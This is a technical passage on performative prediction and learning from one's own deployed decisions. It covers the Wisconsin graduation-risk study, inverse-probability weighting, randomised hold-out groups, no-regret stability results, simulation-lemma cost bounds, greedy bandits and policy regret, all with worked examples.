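The best field evidence on how much predictions alter outcomes comes from schools. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a system that predicted each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) covers about 215,000 students who received scores in eighth grade. The system ranked students fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.80. About 97% of the students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and under 70% of those labelled high-risk.

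To test whether the label itself affected graduation, the researchers used a *regression discontinuity*. They compared students whose scores fell just above and just below a fixed cut-off, who were nearly alike except for the label. Being labelled high risk rather than moderate raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). Being labelled moderate rather than low raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). The label may have helped, but the data are also consistent with no effect.

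The scores were consistently too pessimistic. Among White students with a predicted graduation chance of about 35%, about 80% graduated. Warnings that led to effective help would produce a gap in this direction, but the label's effect of roughly five points at the cut-off is unlikely to explain most of it.

Each year the department trained new models on the five most recent cohorts whose outcomes it knew, which were several years old. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 used students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. The first available scores are from 2013–14. If the delay was always five years, no model before 2018–19 could have been trained on students with scores, and by then everyone in the study had already received theirs. The study therefore measures how much the predictions altered outcomes, but does not test retraining on the altered data.

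Even with more years of data, it would be hard to correct for the effect of the warnings. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores. A student who graduated after a high-risk warning might have had a year of tutoring or no extra help.

### Recording the action and its probability

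The simplest correction is to record the action and use it as an input to the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest this for loans whose interest rate rises with predicted risk. If the model predicts default at a given interest rate, the lender can separate the effect of the rate from the borrower's risk. In the hospital example, recording the treatment would likewise separate the 40% risk from the 20% risk.

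This may fail if the people who get an action differ from those who do not in ways that the records do not show. If doctors give a treatment mainly to patients who look worst at the bedside, treated patients may die more often even though the treatment works. Choosing the action at random, with known probabilities, avoids the problem. *Inverse-probability weighting* then corrects for the fact that some actions are more common than others:

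1. Before acting, record the prediction, the probability of each possible action, and the action drawn.
2. Add the outcome when it is known.
3. Choose a target policy, which is the rule whose results you want to estimate. Divide the probability that this policy would take the recorded action by the recorded probability. The result is the weight of that case.
4. Multiply each outcome by its weight, add up the results, and divide by the number of cases.

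In symbols, if case $i$ has situation $x_i$, action $a_i$ and outcome $r_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{recorded}}(a_i\mid x_i)}\;r_i.$$

*Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces* (2023) credits the method to Horvitz and Thompson's 1952 paper on survey sampling. The filter for police records is a version of this method that drops cases at random instead of giving them smaller weights.

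Suppose a hospital phones high-risk patients after discharge to prevent readmissions. It calls each patient with probability 95%, and wants to know how many would return if it called nobody. Of 1,000 patients, 190 of the 950 it calls are readmitted, as are 20 of the 50 it doesn't call, so the raw readmission rate is 21%. Under the target policy of calling nobody, the probability of no call is 1, so each patient without a call gets a weight of $1/0.05 = 20$, and each patient with a call gets a weight of 0. The estimated readmission rate without calls is $20\times20/1{,}000 = 40\%$, nearly twice the raw rate. When the hospital refits its model, it can multiply each patient's loss by that patient's weight.

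The estimate is right on average but noisy, because each of those 50 patients represents 20 patients. One more readmission among the 50 raises the estimate by two percentage points. The table shows the typical error for different chances of no call, assuming true readmission rates of 40% without a call and 20% with one.

| Chance of no call | Weight | Expected patients without a call, out of 1,000 | Standard error, in percentage points | Expected extra readmissions |
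|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 500 | 2.5 | 100 |
| 5% | 20 | 50 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 0% | Undefined | 0 | No estimate | 0 |

Adding data can make the estimate worse. Suppose the hospital has two batches of 1,000 patients each, one with a 50% chance of no call and the other with a 5% chance. The first batch alone gives a standard error of 2.5 points. Averaging the weighted outcomes over both batches raises it to about 4.6 points, because the large weights in the second batch add noise. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) gives an example in which dropping data makes an estimate more precise for this reason. The hospital can do better by keeping both batches and dividing by the average probability, 27.5%, which lowers the error to about 2.4 points. A learner that accumulates data from many rounds therefore needs the probabilities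 from every round.

If the recorded probability of an action is zero, weighting cannot correct the data. When the hospital calls every high-risk patient, the records look the same whether 10% or 90% of them would return without a call. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (2022) notes more generally that the data contain no information about actions the recorded policy never took. In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) note that hospitals often offer help to everyone above a fixed risk score and nobody below it, which rules out weighting. In the lending simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, an estimator that combines weights with a fitted outcome model diverged, probably because the lender used a fixed cut-off.

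Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, study three ways to proceed when the recorded policy had zero probability of choosing some actions. The learner can rule out the actions it has no data on, extrapolate their outcomes from other cases, or consider only policies close to the recorded one. The ranges that Valdrighi and colleagues use for rejected applicants are a cautious kind of extrapolation. These methods all depend on assumptions or narrow the choice of policies, and none recovers the missing outcomes.

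### Keeping a small randomised group

A randomised group supplies the outcomes that deployment hides or alters. The hospital could call all but a randomly chosen 5% of high-risk patients, or a lender could accept a few randomly chosen applicants below its cut-off. Chen and colleagues point out that this is easier than pausing a programme, because the staff who make the calls can keep working. Randomised data can also help in the search for better policies.

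A randomised trial at Michigan Medicine, a large university hospital, assigned 58% of 1,518 discharged patients to get a follow-up call. The hospital wanted to know whether a new model from the software company Epic ranked patients' readmission risk better than LACE, the index it already used. The standard method compares the two using only the patients without a call. This method needed more than 1,000 trial patients, 423 of them without a call, to have an 80% chance of detecting the small improvement expected.

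Chen and colleagues reduced this to about 200 patients by also using those who got a call. They estimated how likely each of these patients would have been to return without the call, and counted the patient partly as a readmission and partly as a non-readmission. They averaged the result with a second estimate, which subtracts the call's estimated effect from the observed outcome. Including the patients who got a call without this correction required close to 500 patients and gave biased results. The fivefold reduction depends on how well the hospital can estimate those risks and effects, which may be difficult with so few patients.

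The main objection to leaving patients out is ethical. In the example above, leaving out 5% of patients causes about 10 extra readmissions per 1,000. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* discusses a related design, in which doctors treat a *hold-out set* of patients without seeing the model's scores. It argues that updating a clinical model safely requires recent data from care without the model, although patients generally benefit from more accurate models. People in the hold-out set therefore give up a likely benefit so that the model stays useful for later patients. This is easier to justify when nobody knows whether the intervention works, as with the Wisconsin warnings, than when an effective treatment is withheld.

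Updates to a model can sometimes make it possible to estimate the effect of treatment without randomly assigning it. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) gives the example of a patient with a predicted risk of 12%, who is treated when the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%. The effect can be estimated by comparing patients with the same predicted risk before and after the change. This works only for patients whose treatment the update changed. A patient with a predicted risk of 50% is treated under both thresholds, so the data still don't show what would have happened without treatment.

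### Changing people and learning about them

When a model helps more people, fewer remain whose outcomes show what happens without it. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove a related bound on the error of a model fitted to one sample and applied to the wider population. The bound generally rises with the share of people in the sample whose data changed after the predictions.

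One study used German employment records for 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012 to calculate a bound on how far a model's loss in the population could exceed its loss in the sample. Within 14 days, 1,816 of these people (3%) had changed in at least one recorded feature. After the model was refit on the changed data, the bound was about 0.30, of which 0.01 came from ordinary sampling error and 0.29 from the changes. This is large even though few people changed, since a model that gives everyone a 50% chance has a log loss of 0.69. The study also simulated an agency that sent between 1% and 50% of job seekers to training that always worked, and the bound grew as the share sent to training rose.

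These worst-case figures allow for the unlikely case in which the sample reacts by confirming the predictions while the rest of the population does the opposite. Within this framework, the first model, fitted before anyone reacted, has the tightest guarantee, and Rodemann and colleagues recommend using it instead of the retrained models. That advice makes sense if the model's influence is the main source of change, but an old model will also miss changes in the job market unrelated to its predictions. Rodemann and colleagues also recommend keeping the later data, because it shows how many people react to a deployment and so improves the estimate of how far the wider population will shift.

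## What does a no-regret guarantee establish about a model's predictions?

A no-regret guarantee holds for any sequence of data, including data that the learner's own models caused. Farina and Perdomo used this to prove that every no-regret learner reaches a form of stability, however strongly or abruptly people react to the model. Retraining on only the latest data, by contrast, is guaranteed to settle only if people react weakly and smoothly.

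### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a learner deploys the models $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$, and round $t$ yields one data point $z_t$ from $D(\theta_t)$. The mixture in the theorem is a random choice among these $T$ models, each with equal probability. For any single competing model $\theta'$, in expectation over the data from the run,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta_t)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta')\;+\;\frac{\text{Regret}_T}{T}.$$

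The left side is the mixture's loss on the data it causes, and the sum on the right is the competitor's loss on the same data. The mixture's *stability gap* is the largest amount by which any competitor's loss is lower than its own. If regret per round is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.01. The theorem requires a bounded loss and a learner whose next model depends only on past data, but it assumes nothing about the distribution map.

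The proof is short. Let $g_t(z)=\ell(z;\theta_t)-\ell(z;\theta')$ be the amount by which the deployed model does worse than the competitor on a data point $z$. Adding and subtracting the value that actually occurred gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,g_t(z)\;=\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\Bigl[\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,g_t(z)-g_t(z_t)\Bigr]\;+\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T g_t(z_t).$$

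Each term in square brackets is sampling error, the difference between what round $t$ would produce on average and what it did produce. The learner fixed $\theta_t$ before $z_t$ arrived, so each term averages to zero given everything before round $t$. The last sum is the learner's extra loss on the real data, which is at most the regret.

In the graduation example, where students graduate only if the deployed prediction is 1/2 or less, accumulated retraining has a total squared error of 4.44 over the first ten rounds. A constant prediction of 1/2 would have had a total of 2.5 on the same outcomes, so the regret is 1.94. Each model can produce only one outcome, so the sampling terms are zero and the stability gap of the ten-model mixture is the regret divided by ten, or 0.19. After 1,000 rounds the gap is about 0.003.

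In a single run of a noisier problem, the sampling terms do not cancel exactly. The competitor could also be chosen after the run because it happens to suit the data. Farina and Perdomo cover this case with an extra term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$. For example, with 1,000 candidate models, losses between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, this term is at most about 0.09 in 95% of runs. They leave open whether the bound for single runs can shrink as fast as the one for the average.

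### How many rounds it takes

Any known bound on regret now becomes a bound on the stability gap. For accumulated retraining, dividing the earlier regret bound by $T$ gives a gap of at most

$$\frac{G^2}{2m}\cdot\frac{\ln T+1}{T}.$$

Online gradient descent, which takes one gradient step per round and deploys the result, has the same bound if the step in round $t$ has size $1/(mt)$. If the loss is convex but has no guaranteed curvature, and no two models are more than $W$ apart, steps of size $W/(G\sqrt t)$ give a gap of at most $\frac32\,GW/\sqrt T$.

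Accumulated retraining can fail when the loss is absolute error and outcomes alternate. Its average regret could stay at 0.25 forever, while that of gradient descent still goes to zero. The table gives the bounds for predictions and outcomes between 0 and 1.

| Rounds | Gap in the graduation example | Bound for accumulated retraining, squared error | Bound for gradient descent, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
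| 10 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.056 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.047 |

Ordinary linear and logistic regression fall between these two cases. The loss on a single customer's record curves only in the direction of that customer's features, so no positive $m$ holds in every direction. The online Newton step method uses the curvature that builds up over many records, and its stability gap shrinks as $d\ln T/T$ for a model with $d$ parameters.

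### Several learners and long memories

Drivers in one city may use several navigation apps, and each app changes the traffic that the others predict. Farina and Perdomo extend the theorem to this case. If every app runs a no-regret learner on its own data, then no app could do much better on average by switching to a fixed model while the others carry on as before. The possible gain is at most the largest regret per round among the apps. The mixture has to draw every app's model from the same round, since a combination of models from different rounds may never have occurred.

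An earlier result by Narang and colleagues required $\sum_i r_i^2 < 1$, where $r_i$ is the ratio $\varepsilon L/m$ for learner $i$. Three apps with a ratio of 0.5 each satisfy this condition, because the sum is 0.75, but a fourth brings the sum to 1, which violates it. The regret argument has no such limit on the number of learners.

The proof also works if the data in round $t$ depend in any way on all the models deployed so far, $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_t$. A listener's taste in music, for example, may depend on years of recommendations. The proof only requires the learner to fix $\theta_t$ before the data arrive. But with this kind of dependence, the proof shows only that no fixed model would have predicted the data from that particular run much better than the deployed models did. Someone who later deployed a random model from the sequence would do so after a different history and might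 get quite different data.

### Why the guarantee is about a mixture

The graduation example has no single stable model, but a mixture that predicts 0.50 or 0.51 on a fair coin toss is almost stable. Half the students graduate, and no fixed prediction does better than the mixture by more than about 0.005. A mixture is awkward to deploy, though, because a school district would have to draw a model at random before each prediction and might struggle to explain this to parents.

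Even when a stable model exists, finding it can be computationally hard. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding an approximately stable model is *PPAD-complete* when $\varepsilon L/m$ is just above 1, the point at which latest-only retraining loses its guarantee. This means it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Such problems always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient method for finding one, and most researchers doubt that such a method exists. The problem stays this hard even if the loss is a squared distance and people's reactions are linear up to an additive constant.

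The proof disguises a hard problem as a retraining problem. Take any function $F$ from models to models for which it is hard to find a fixed point, a model $\theta$ with $F(\theta)=\theta$. Then imagine a population whose reactions make each refit produce

$$G(\theta)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta+\lambda F(\theta)$$

for some small $\lambda$. Refitting leaves a model unchanged exactly when $F$ does, so a stable model solves the original problem. Since $\lambda$ is small, each refit moves the model only slightly, and $\varepsilon L/m$ can be barely above 1. The price of a small $\lambda$ is that the learner must find the stable model more precisely.

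Anagnostides and colleagues also proved a limit that does not rely on unproved assumptions about computation. In the worst case, a learner that can only deploy models and refit them needs a number of refits that grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even if it uses a better rule for choosing models than deploying its latest refit. These worst cases occur in many dimensions. In the example with one parameter and feedback of −1.2, trial and error would find the stable model at 0.455. An efficient algorithm also exists when $\varepsilon L/m$ exceeds 1 by a small enough margin for the required precision.

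Mixtures avoid this difficulty when the loss is convex. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, explain why with a game between two players. One chooses a mixture to deploy, and the other chooses a competing model and wins the amount by which its loss is lower than the mixture's on the data that results from deploying the mixture. If the competing model had to be announced first, the mixture player could deploy the same model, and the difference would be zero. By the minimax theorem, the order of play doesn't change the value of the game when the loss is convex. So there are mixtures with a stability gap arbitrarily close to zero, though a gap of exactly zero may be out of reach.

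Without convexity, even this can fail. In the paper's example, a prediction $\theta$ between 0 and 1 always comes true, so $z=\theta$, but the loss is $1-(z-\theta)^2$, which falls as the prediction gets further from the outcome. Every deployed model therefore has a loss of 1, the highest possible. For any mixture of deployed models, a competitor fixed at 0 or one fixed at 1 has an average loss at least 1/4 lower. The theorem about regret remains true, but no learner of the kind it covers can have vanishing regret here. Neural network losses are not convex in the weights, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining a network will work well, though it may in practice.

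### Finding a stable mixture in few deployments

A thousand rounds is a lot for an organisation that releases a few dozen models a year. The method in Farina and Perdomo's paper on deployments needs far fewer. It starts with a region of candidate models, deploys one near the middle, and collects a batch of data. The average gradient of the loss on that batch shows which direction would lower the loss if the data stayed the same, and the method discards the part of the region in the opposite direction from the deployed model. It repeats these steps until the region is small enough, then computes, without further deployments, how often the mixture should use each deployed model.

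With one parameter, the method repeatedly halves the range of values it considers. In the graduation example, it first deploys 1/2. Everyone graduates, so a higher prediction would have fit better, and the method keeps the range from 1/2 to 1. It then deploys 3/4, nobody graduates, and the range shrinks to between 1/2 and 3/4. The eighth model is about 0.504. An equal mixture of this model and the first has a stability gap of about 0.002, which is smaller than the gap accumulated retraining achieves in 1,000 rounds.

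In general, the number of deployments grows roughly as $d\ln(1/\tau)$ for $d$ parameters and a stability gap of $\tau$. With 10 parameters and a gap of 0.001, that is about 70 deployments, ignoring constants, compared with about a million under the general bound for gradient descent. The method reduces the number of deployments but not the amount of data, since each of the 70 models may need a batch of about a million examples if the loss has no curvature. Farina and Perdomo also proved that no method can do much better when the gap is small compared with $1/d$.

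The method suits small models best. For a million parameters and a gap of 0.01, the same formula gives over 4 million deployments. Gradient descent needs about 10,000, because its bound does not directly depend on the number of parameters.

If $\varepsilon L/m$ is at most 1 and the batches are large enough, the average of the parameters in the mixture is an approximately stable model, so the organisation doesn't need to randomise. This holds even when the ratio is exactly 1, as it is when the loss is squared error and the outcome is $1-\theta$. In that case, latest-only retraining that starts at 0 alternates between 0 and 1 forever, although 1/2 is stable. When the ratio is above 1, averaging can fail. In the graduation example, the average of 0.50 and 0.51 is 0.505, and nobody would graduate if the school always used it.

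### Predicting what a policy will cost

A learned *dynamics model* takes a system's current state and an action, and gives probabilities for the next state. In each round, the learner fits the model, uses a planner to search for a policy that does well according to the model, runs that policy, and adds the observed transitions to the data pool. Ross and Bagnell analysed this loop as an extension of DAgger in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012).

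Planning can make the distribution map jump. If a small change in predicted travel times makes the side road look faster than the highway, every car switches to it and the data change completely. The regret argument still holds when the map jumps like this, whereas the convergence theorem for latest-only retraining no longer applies.

It remains to connect accurate predictions of the next state with accurate predictions of total cost. Suppose each step costs an amount within a known range of width $C$, and a cost one step later counts $\gamma$ times as much. Let $V(s)$ be the policy's true expected total cost from state $s$, and $\hat V(s)$ the total that the model predicts. The cost function is known, so the two totals agree about the current step and can differ only from the next state on. If $s'$ is the real next state and $\hat s'$ the one drawn from the model, then

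$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s')-\hat V(s')\bigr]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat V(s')-\hat V(\hat s')\bigr].$$

The first term on the right is the original difference, taken one step later at a state the policy actually reaches. Applying the equation repeatedly to this term leaves a sum of the second terms, one for each step of the real run.

Each of those terms is small if the model is accurate. Measure the model's error by adding up the absolute differences between its probabilities and the true ones. An error of $e$ means that the model puts $e/2$ of the probability on the wrong next states. Predicted totals can differ by at most $C/(1-\gamma)$ from one state to another, so a single step contributes at most $\gamma\cdot\frac e2\cdot\frac{C}{1-\gamma}$. The discount weights on the steps add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which gives

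$$\bigl|\text{true cost}-\text{predicted cost}\bigr|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,C}{2(1-\gamma)^2}\;\times\;\text{on-policy error}.$$

The on-policy error is the average of $e$ over the states and actions the policy visits, with less weight on later steps. Ross and Bagnell sample data with these weights by ending each run with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step and keeping only the last transition.

With $\gamma=0.9$ and per-step costs between 0 and 1, total cost lies between 0 and 10, and an on-policy error of 0.01 puts the predicted total within 0.45 of the true one. The bound is much looser for long tasks. With $\gamma=0.99$, total cost lies between 0 and 100, and the same error allows a gap of 49.5, about half the range.

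The bound is close to the best possible when the error is small. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give an example that, restated in terms of costs, has one state that costs 1 per step forever and another that costs nothing. The model wrongly gives a 0.5% chance per step of moving from the first state to the second. With $\gamma=0.9$, the true cost is 10 and the model predicts 9.57, a gap of 0.43. Lobel and Parr prove that no error of this size can produce a larger gap. Their exact formula improves on the simple bound for long tasks, giving 33 instead of 49.5 with $\gamma=0.99$. The simple bound is too high there because it counts new errors even after the model has already gone wrong.

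Their result assumes a limit on the model's error in every state. No-regret learning can't guarantee this, because its data come only from states that its policies reach. The on-policy version needs only a limit on the average error in those states, which low regret can help provide. If the learner uses log loss, its average excess loss over a perfect model is at most the excess loss of the best model in its class on the pooled data, plus the average regret per round. An average excess loss of $k$ means an average on-policy error of at most $\sqrt{2k}$. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 with this bound, the excess loss must be at most 0.00005.

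So if the class contains an accurate model, the learner's cost predictions for its own policies become accurate on average. This is useful because a planner tends to exploit mistakes in its model. If the model wrongly predicts a low cost for a tight helicopter turn, the planner may choose that turn, the run goes badly, and the next refit includes data from that run. A learner with low regret cannot make such optimistic mistakes in most rounds if some model in its class would have avoided them. Accurate predictions do not make the policies good, because a model can correctly predict that a poor policy will have a high cost.

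### Is this a protection against distribution shift?

A regret bound holds for any sequence of data, so it may seem to make a system immune to distribution shift. There is a reasonable argument for this. If a bound allows total regret of about $\sqrt T$, and the learner has already incurred that much in training, it can incur little more later. The extra regret per round should be around $1/\sqrt T$, whatever data arrive after deployment.

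Nobody can deliberately use up all the regret that the bound allows. Doing so would require both a search that finds every kind of mistake the model can make and an exact value for the worst possible regret. Suppose the bound allows a total regret of 3,000 and the learner has reached only 2,000. The learner could then get the next 1,000 questions wrong, while some fixed model got them all right, without violating the bound. A shift in the data at any time after deployment could cause such a run of errors.

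The guarantee also applies only to a learner that keeps receiving corrections. If engineers train a model and then freeze it, the bound does not cover data that arrive afterwards. Even with continued training, correction comes after the mistake, which is too late if one mistake can be catastrophic. Corrections that come from people may also arrive slowly compared with how fast an automated system acts.

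An average guarantee is still enough for some jobs. Suppose a model searches for flaws in another system before that system's release. If the model fails on 10% of its attempts, 10% of the tests are wasted, and engineers can run more. This is much less serious than a released system failing on 10% of its inputs. In the example with 1,000 possible errors in a row, 1,001 attempts would guarantee at least one success, provided that some fixed model in the class succeeds every time. That may be a small share of the attempts made in training.

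### What the average leaves open

Low average regret does not make the last model accurate. After 1,000 rounds of accumulated retraining in the graduation example, the mixture's stability gap is 0.003, but the next model predicts 1/2. On the data that deploying this model alone would produce, a prediction of 1 would beat it by 0.25. Ross and Bagnell found that the last policy often does as well as the rest in practice, but they could guarantee this only if the distributions of states and actions that successive policies produce converge. If these distributions end up within 0.01 of a limit, the last policy eventually performs at most 0.1 worse than the mixture when $\gamma=0.9$ and $C=1$. If they don't settle near a limit, the safer choices are the mixture or the policy with the best measured performance.

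Regret is also relative to the models the learner can choose from. In one of Ross and Bagnell's helicopter simulations, the controls took effect one step late. A model that uses only the current state cannot represent this delay, however much data it gets. Its regret can still go to zero, because every other model in the class has the same limitation. The pool may also become harder to fit as it grows, since one simple model has to describe the states that many different policies reach. A persistently high error on the pool suggests that the class is too limited, but this can be hard to recognise in a noisy system, where even a perfect model has some log loss.

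A model can be badly wrong in rare situations without affecting the average error much. An average error of 0.01 is compatible with a model that is perfect in 99.5% of cases and completely wrong in the other 0.5%. The cost bound accounts for such errors only if $C$ is at least the largest possible cost. If a crash costs 1,000 and an ordinary step costs at most 1, then $C$ must be 1,000 rather than 1, which raises the guaranteed gap from 0.45 to 450.

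The guarantee's largest omission is that it does not cover policies the learner never runs. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the cost bound for a policy other than the one that collected the data. This version adds a term for how much the two policies differ, and accurate predictions on the collected data do not reduce that term. If a traffic model wrongly predicts an hour's delay on a road and therefore sends nobody there, no new trips are recorded that could reveal the error, and it adds nothing to the model's regret.

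## Why can a model that predicts well leave a poor policy in place?

A planner uses a learned model to predict how well the current policy will perform and to judge whether another policy would perform better. Data from the current policy mainly correct the model's predictions about that policy.

Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected cost of a policy $\pi$, and $\hat J(\pi)$ the cost the model predicts. If the planner chose $\hat\pi$ and $\pi'$ is a better policy, the extra cost splits into three parts:

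$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi')=\underbrace{J(\hat\pi)-\hat J(\hat\pi)}_{\substack{\text{model's error on}\\ \text{the chosen policy}}}+\underbrace{\hat J(\hat\pi)-\hat J(\pi')}_{\text{planner's error}}+\underbrace{\hat J(\pi')-J(\pi')}_{\substack{\text{model's error on}\\ \text{the better policy}}}$$

This is an identity because the predicted costs cancel. On-policy retraining reduces the model's error on the chosen policy, because that policy produces the new data. The planner's error is positive when the search misses a policy with a lower predicted cost, and collecting more data does not improve the search. The model's error on the better policy does harm when the model overestimates that policy's cost. Retraining reduces this error only if data from the chosen policy happen to be informative about the better one.

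Ross and Bagnell prove a bound with the same three parts for a model fitted to a single batch of data. For both the chosen policy and the better one, they multiply the model's average error on the batch by a mismatch factor, which is the largest ratio between how often the policy produces some combination of state and action and how often that combination appears in the data. If the better policy spends 20% of its time on a road that supplies 0.1% of the data, its factor is at least 200. In the earlier example, the predicted total cost was within 0.45 of the truth. A factor of 200 widens that guarantee to 90, which is more than the total cost's entire range of 0 to 10. Sampling from the current policy removes the factor for the chosen policy but not for the better one.

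Ross and Bagnell saw the effect in their simulated helicopter. An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng used expert demonstrations in the first round and data from its own policies after that. On the hovering task, it improved on its first policy and then levelled off. Ross and Bagnell attributed the levelling off to the lack of exploration after the first round.

### Two routes

Suppose a delivery company sends a van out every day by route A or route B. A trip normally costs 5 by A and 3 by B. The early data contain some normal trips by A and one trip by B, on a day when roadworks raised its cost to 8. The model therefore predicts 5 for A and 8 for B, and the planner chooses A. The trip costs 5, as predicted, so when the company refits on all its data, the predictions stay the same and the planner keeps choosing A. Every prediction for A is right, but the company spends 2 more a day than it would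 by using B.

In the three-part split, the model's error on A is 0, the planner's error is 5 − 8 = −3, and the model's error on B is 8 − 3 = 5. These add up to 2. The planner worked perfectly, because A is the best route according to the model.

Now suppose the early record for B was too low instead, at 1.

| Day | Prediction for B, if the early record was 8 | Cost that day | Prediction for B, if the early record was 1 | Cost that day |
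|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Limit | 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Because route B's recorded cost is low, the company sends the van that way, and each trip brings the prediction closer to the truth. Even if B were really the worse route, at a cost of 7, the company would take it a few times, see the average rise above 5, and go back to A. The loop therefore corrects errors that make an option look better than it is, but not those that make it look worse.

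An overestimate persists only if it changes the choice. If the early estimate for B had been 4.5, the planner would still have chosen B, and the new trips would have corrected the estimate. An underestimate can also persist if the option still looks worse than the current one. The planner will never try a third route whose true figure is 9 and whose prediction is 6, but that does no harm.

### How often does a learner get stuck?

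A *greedy* learner always takes the action that looks best in the data so far. Suppose one treatment succeeds 70% of the time and another 50%, and a greedy learner starts with one trial of each. With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%, the better treatment fails its trial and the worse one succeeds. The learner then uses the worse treatment forever, because the better one has an observed success rate of 0 and the worse one's rate can never fall to 0 after a success.

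Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out when this can happen if the learner knows something about how the actions are related. They call a false model a *decoy* if it rates a suboptimal action best and is right about that action's value. In the route example, "A costs 5 and B costs 8" is a decoy. When a greedy learner considers finitely many models, one of them true, it can get stuck if and only if one of the others is a decoy. If there is a decoy and the learner starts by trying each action once, it has some chance of taking the wrong action in every later round. If there is no decoy, its total loss relative to the best action grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

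Knowledge about one action can rule out decoys for another. If the company knew that the costs of the two routes always add up to 8, it could infer that B costs 3 after learning that A costs 5. Such cases seem to be the exception. Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy learning fails for almost all problems in several standard families, including those where the value of an action is a linear function of its features.

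Variety in the situations can help. If A were better in dry weather and B in wet weather, the van would use both routes without anyone planning an experiment. Greedy learning succeeds when the value of an action is linear in the features of the situation and the situations are diverse enough. It fails for almost all problems if the learner knows only that similar situations have similar values. The theorem gives only a lower bound on the probability of failure, and that bound can be tiny. Slivkins and colleagues note that large-scale experiments have given mixed results, with greedy learning doing well in some. A company that retrains on its own data therefore won't necessarily be stuck with a poor policy, but it can't tell from accurate predictions whether it is.

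### Regret and policy regret

In the route example, the learner has zero regret, because its loss is its prediction error and no other model predicts the trips by A more accurately.

One might hope to fix this by making the loss the quantity that matters, such as the cost itself. That isn't enough if the world reacts to the learner, as Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) explain in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. Let $\ell_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the loss in round $t$, which may depend on every choice so far. Ordinary regret compares the learner with a fixed choice $a$ like this:

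$$\text{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)-\min_a\sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a).$$

The competitor inherits the learner's history in every round. It makes its own choice in round 100, but the world is still responding to the 99 choices the learner made. *Policy regret* gives the competitor its own history:

$$\text{Policy regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)-\min_a\sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t(a,\dots,a).$$

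Regret can compare a learner's results with those of a fixed choice under the conditions the learner created, or under the conditions that choice would have created. The two measures are equal if past choices don't affect later conditions. Otherwise, a learner can get low regret on the first measure by making the alternatives perform badly too. Suppose a shop charges so much in its first week that all its customers leave for good. From then on it earns nothing at any price, so no fixed price would have done better in those weeks, and the shop has almost no regret on the first measure. A shop that had charged a reasonable price from the start would still have customers.

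Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret in every possible world. Any learner makes some first choice with positive probability $p$. Suppose the loss in every later round is 1 if the learner began with that choice and 0 if it didn't. Over $T$ rounds, the learner loses about $pT$ on average, while always making a different choice would lose nothing. Ordinary regret is zero, because from the second round on the loss is the same whatever the learner does. More data or a better algorithm would not help, because only the first choice affects the loss, and the learner makes it before it has any data.

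The outlook is better if the world forgets. Suppose the loss depends only on the current choice and the $m$ choices before it. Arora and colleagues take any algorithm with low ordinary regret and make it hold each choice for a block of $\tau$ rounds, then give it the average loss of the block as if that were a single round. In the first $m$ rounds of a block, the world is still reacting to the previous choice. In the rest, the loss is what it would have been if the current choice had always been in force. If losses lie between 0 and 1, $\tau$ is larger than $m$, and the original algorithm has regret of at most $R(n)$ after $n$ rounds, the policy regret is at most

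$$\tau\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

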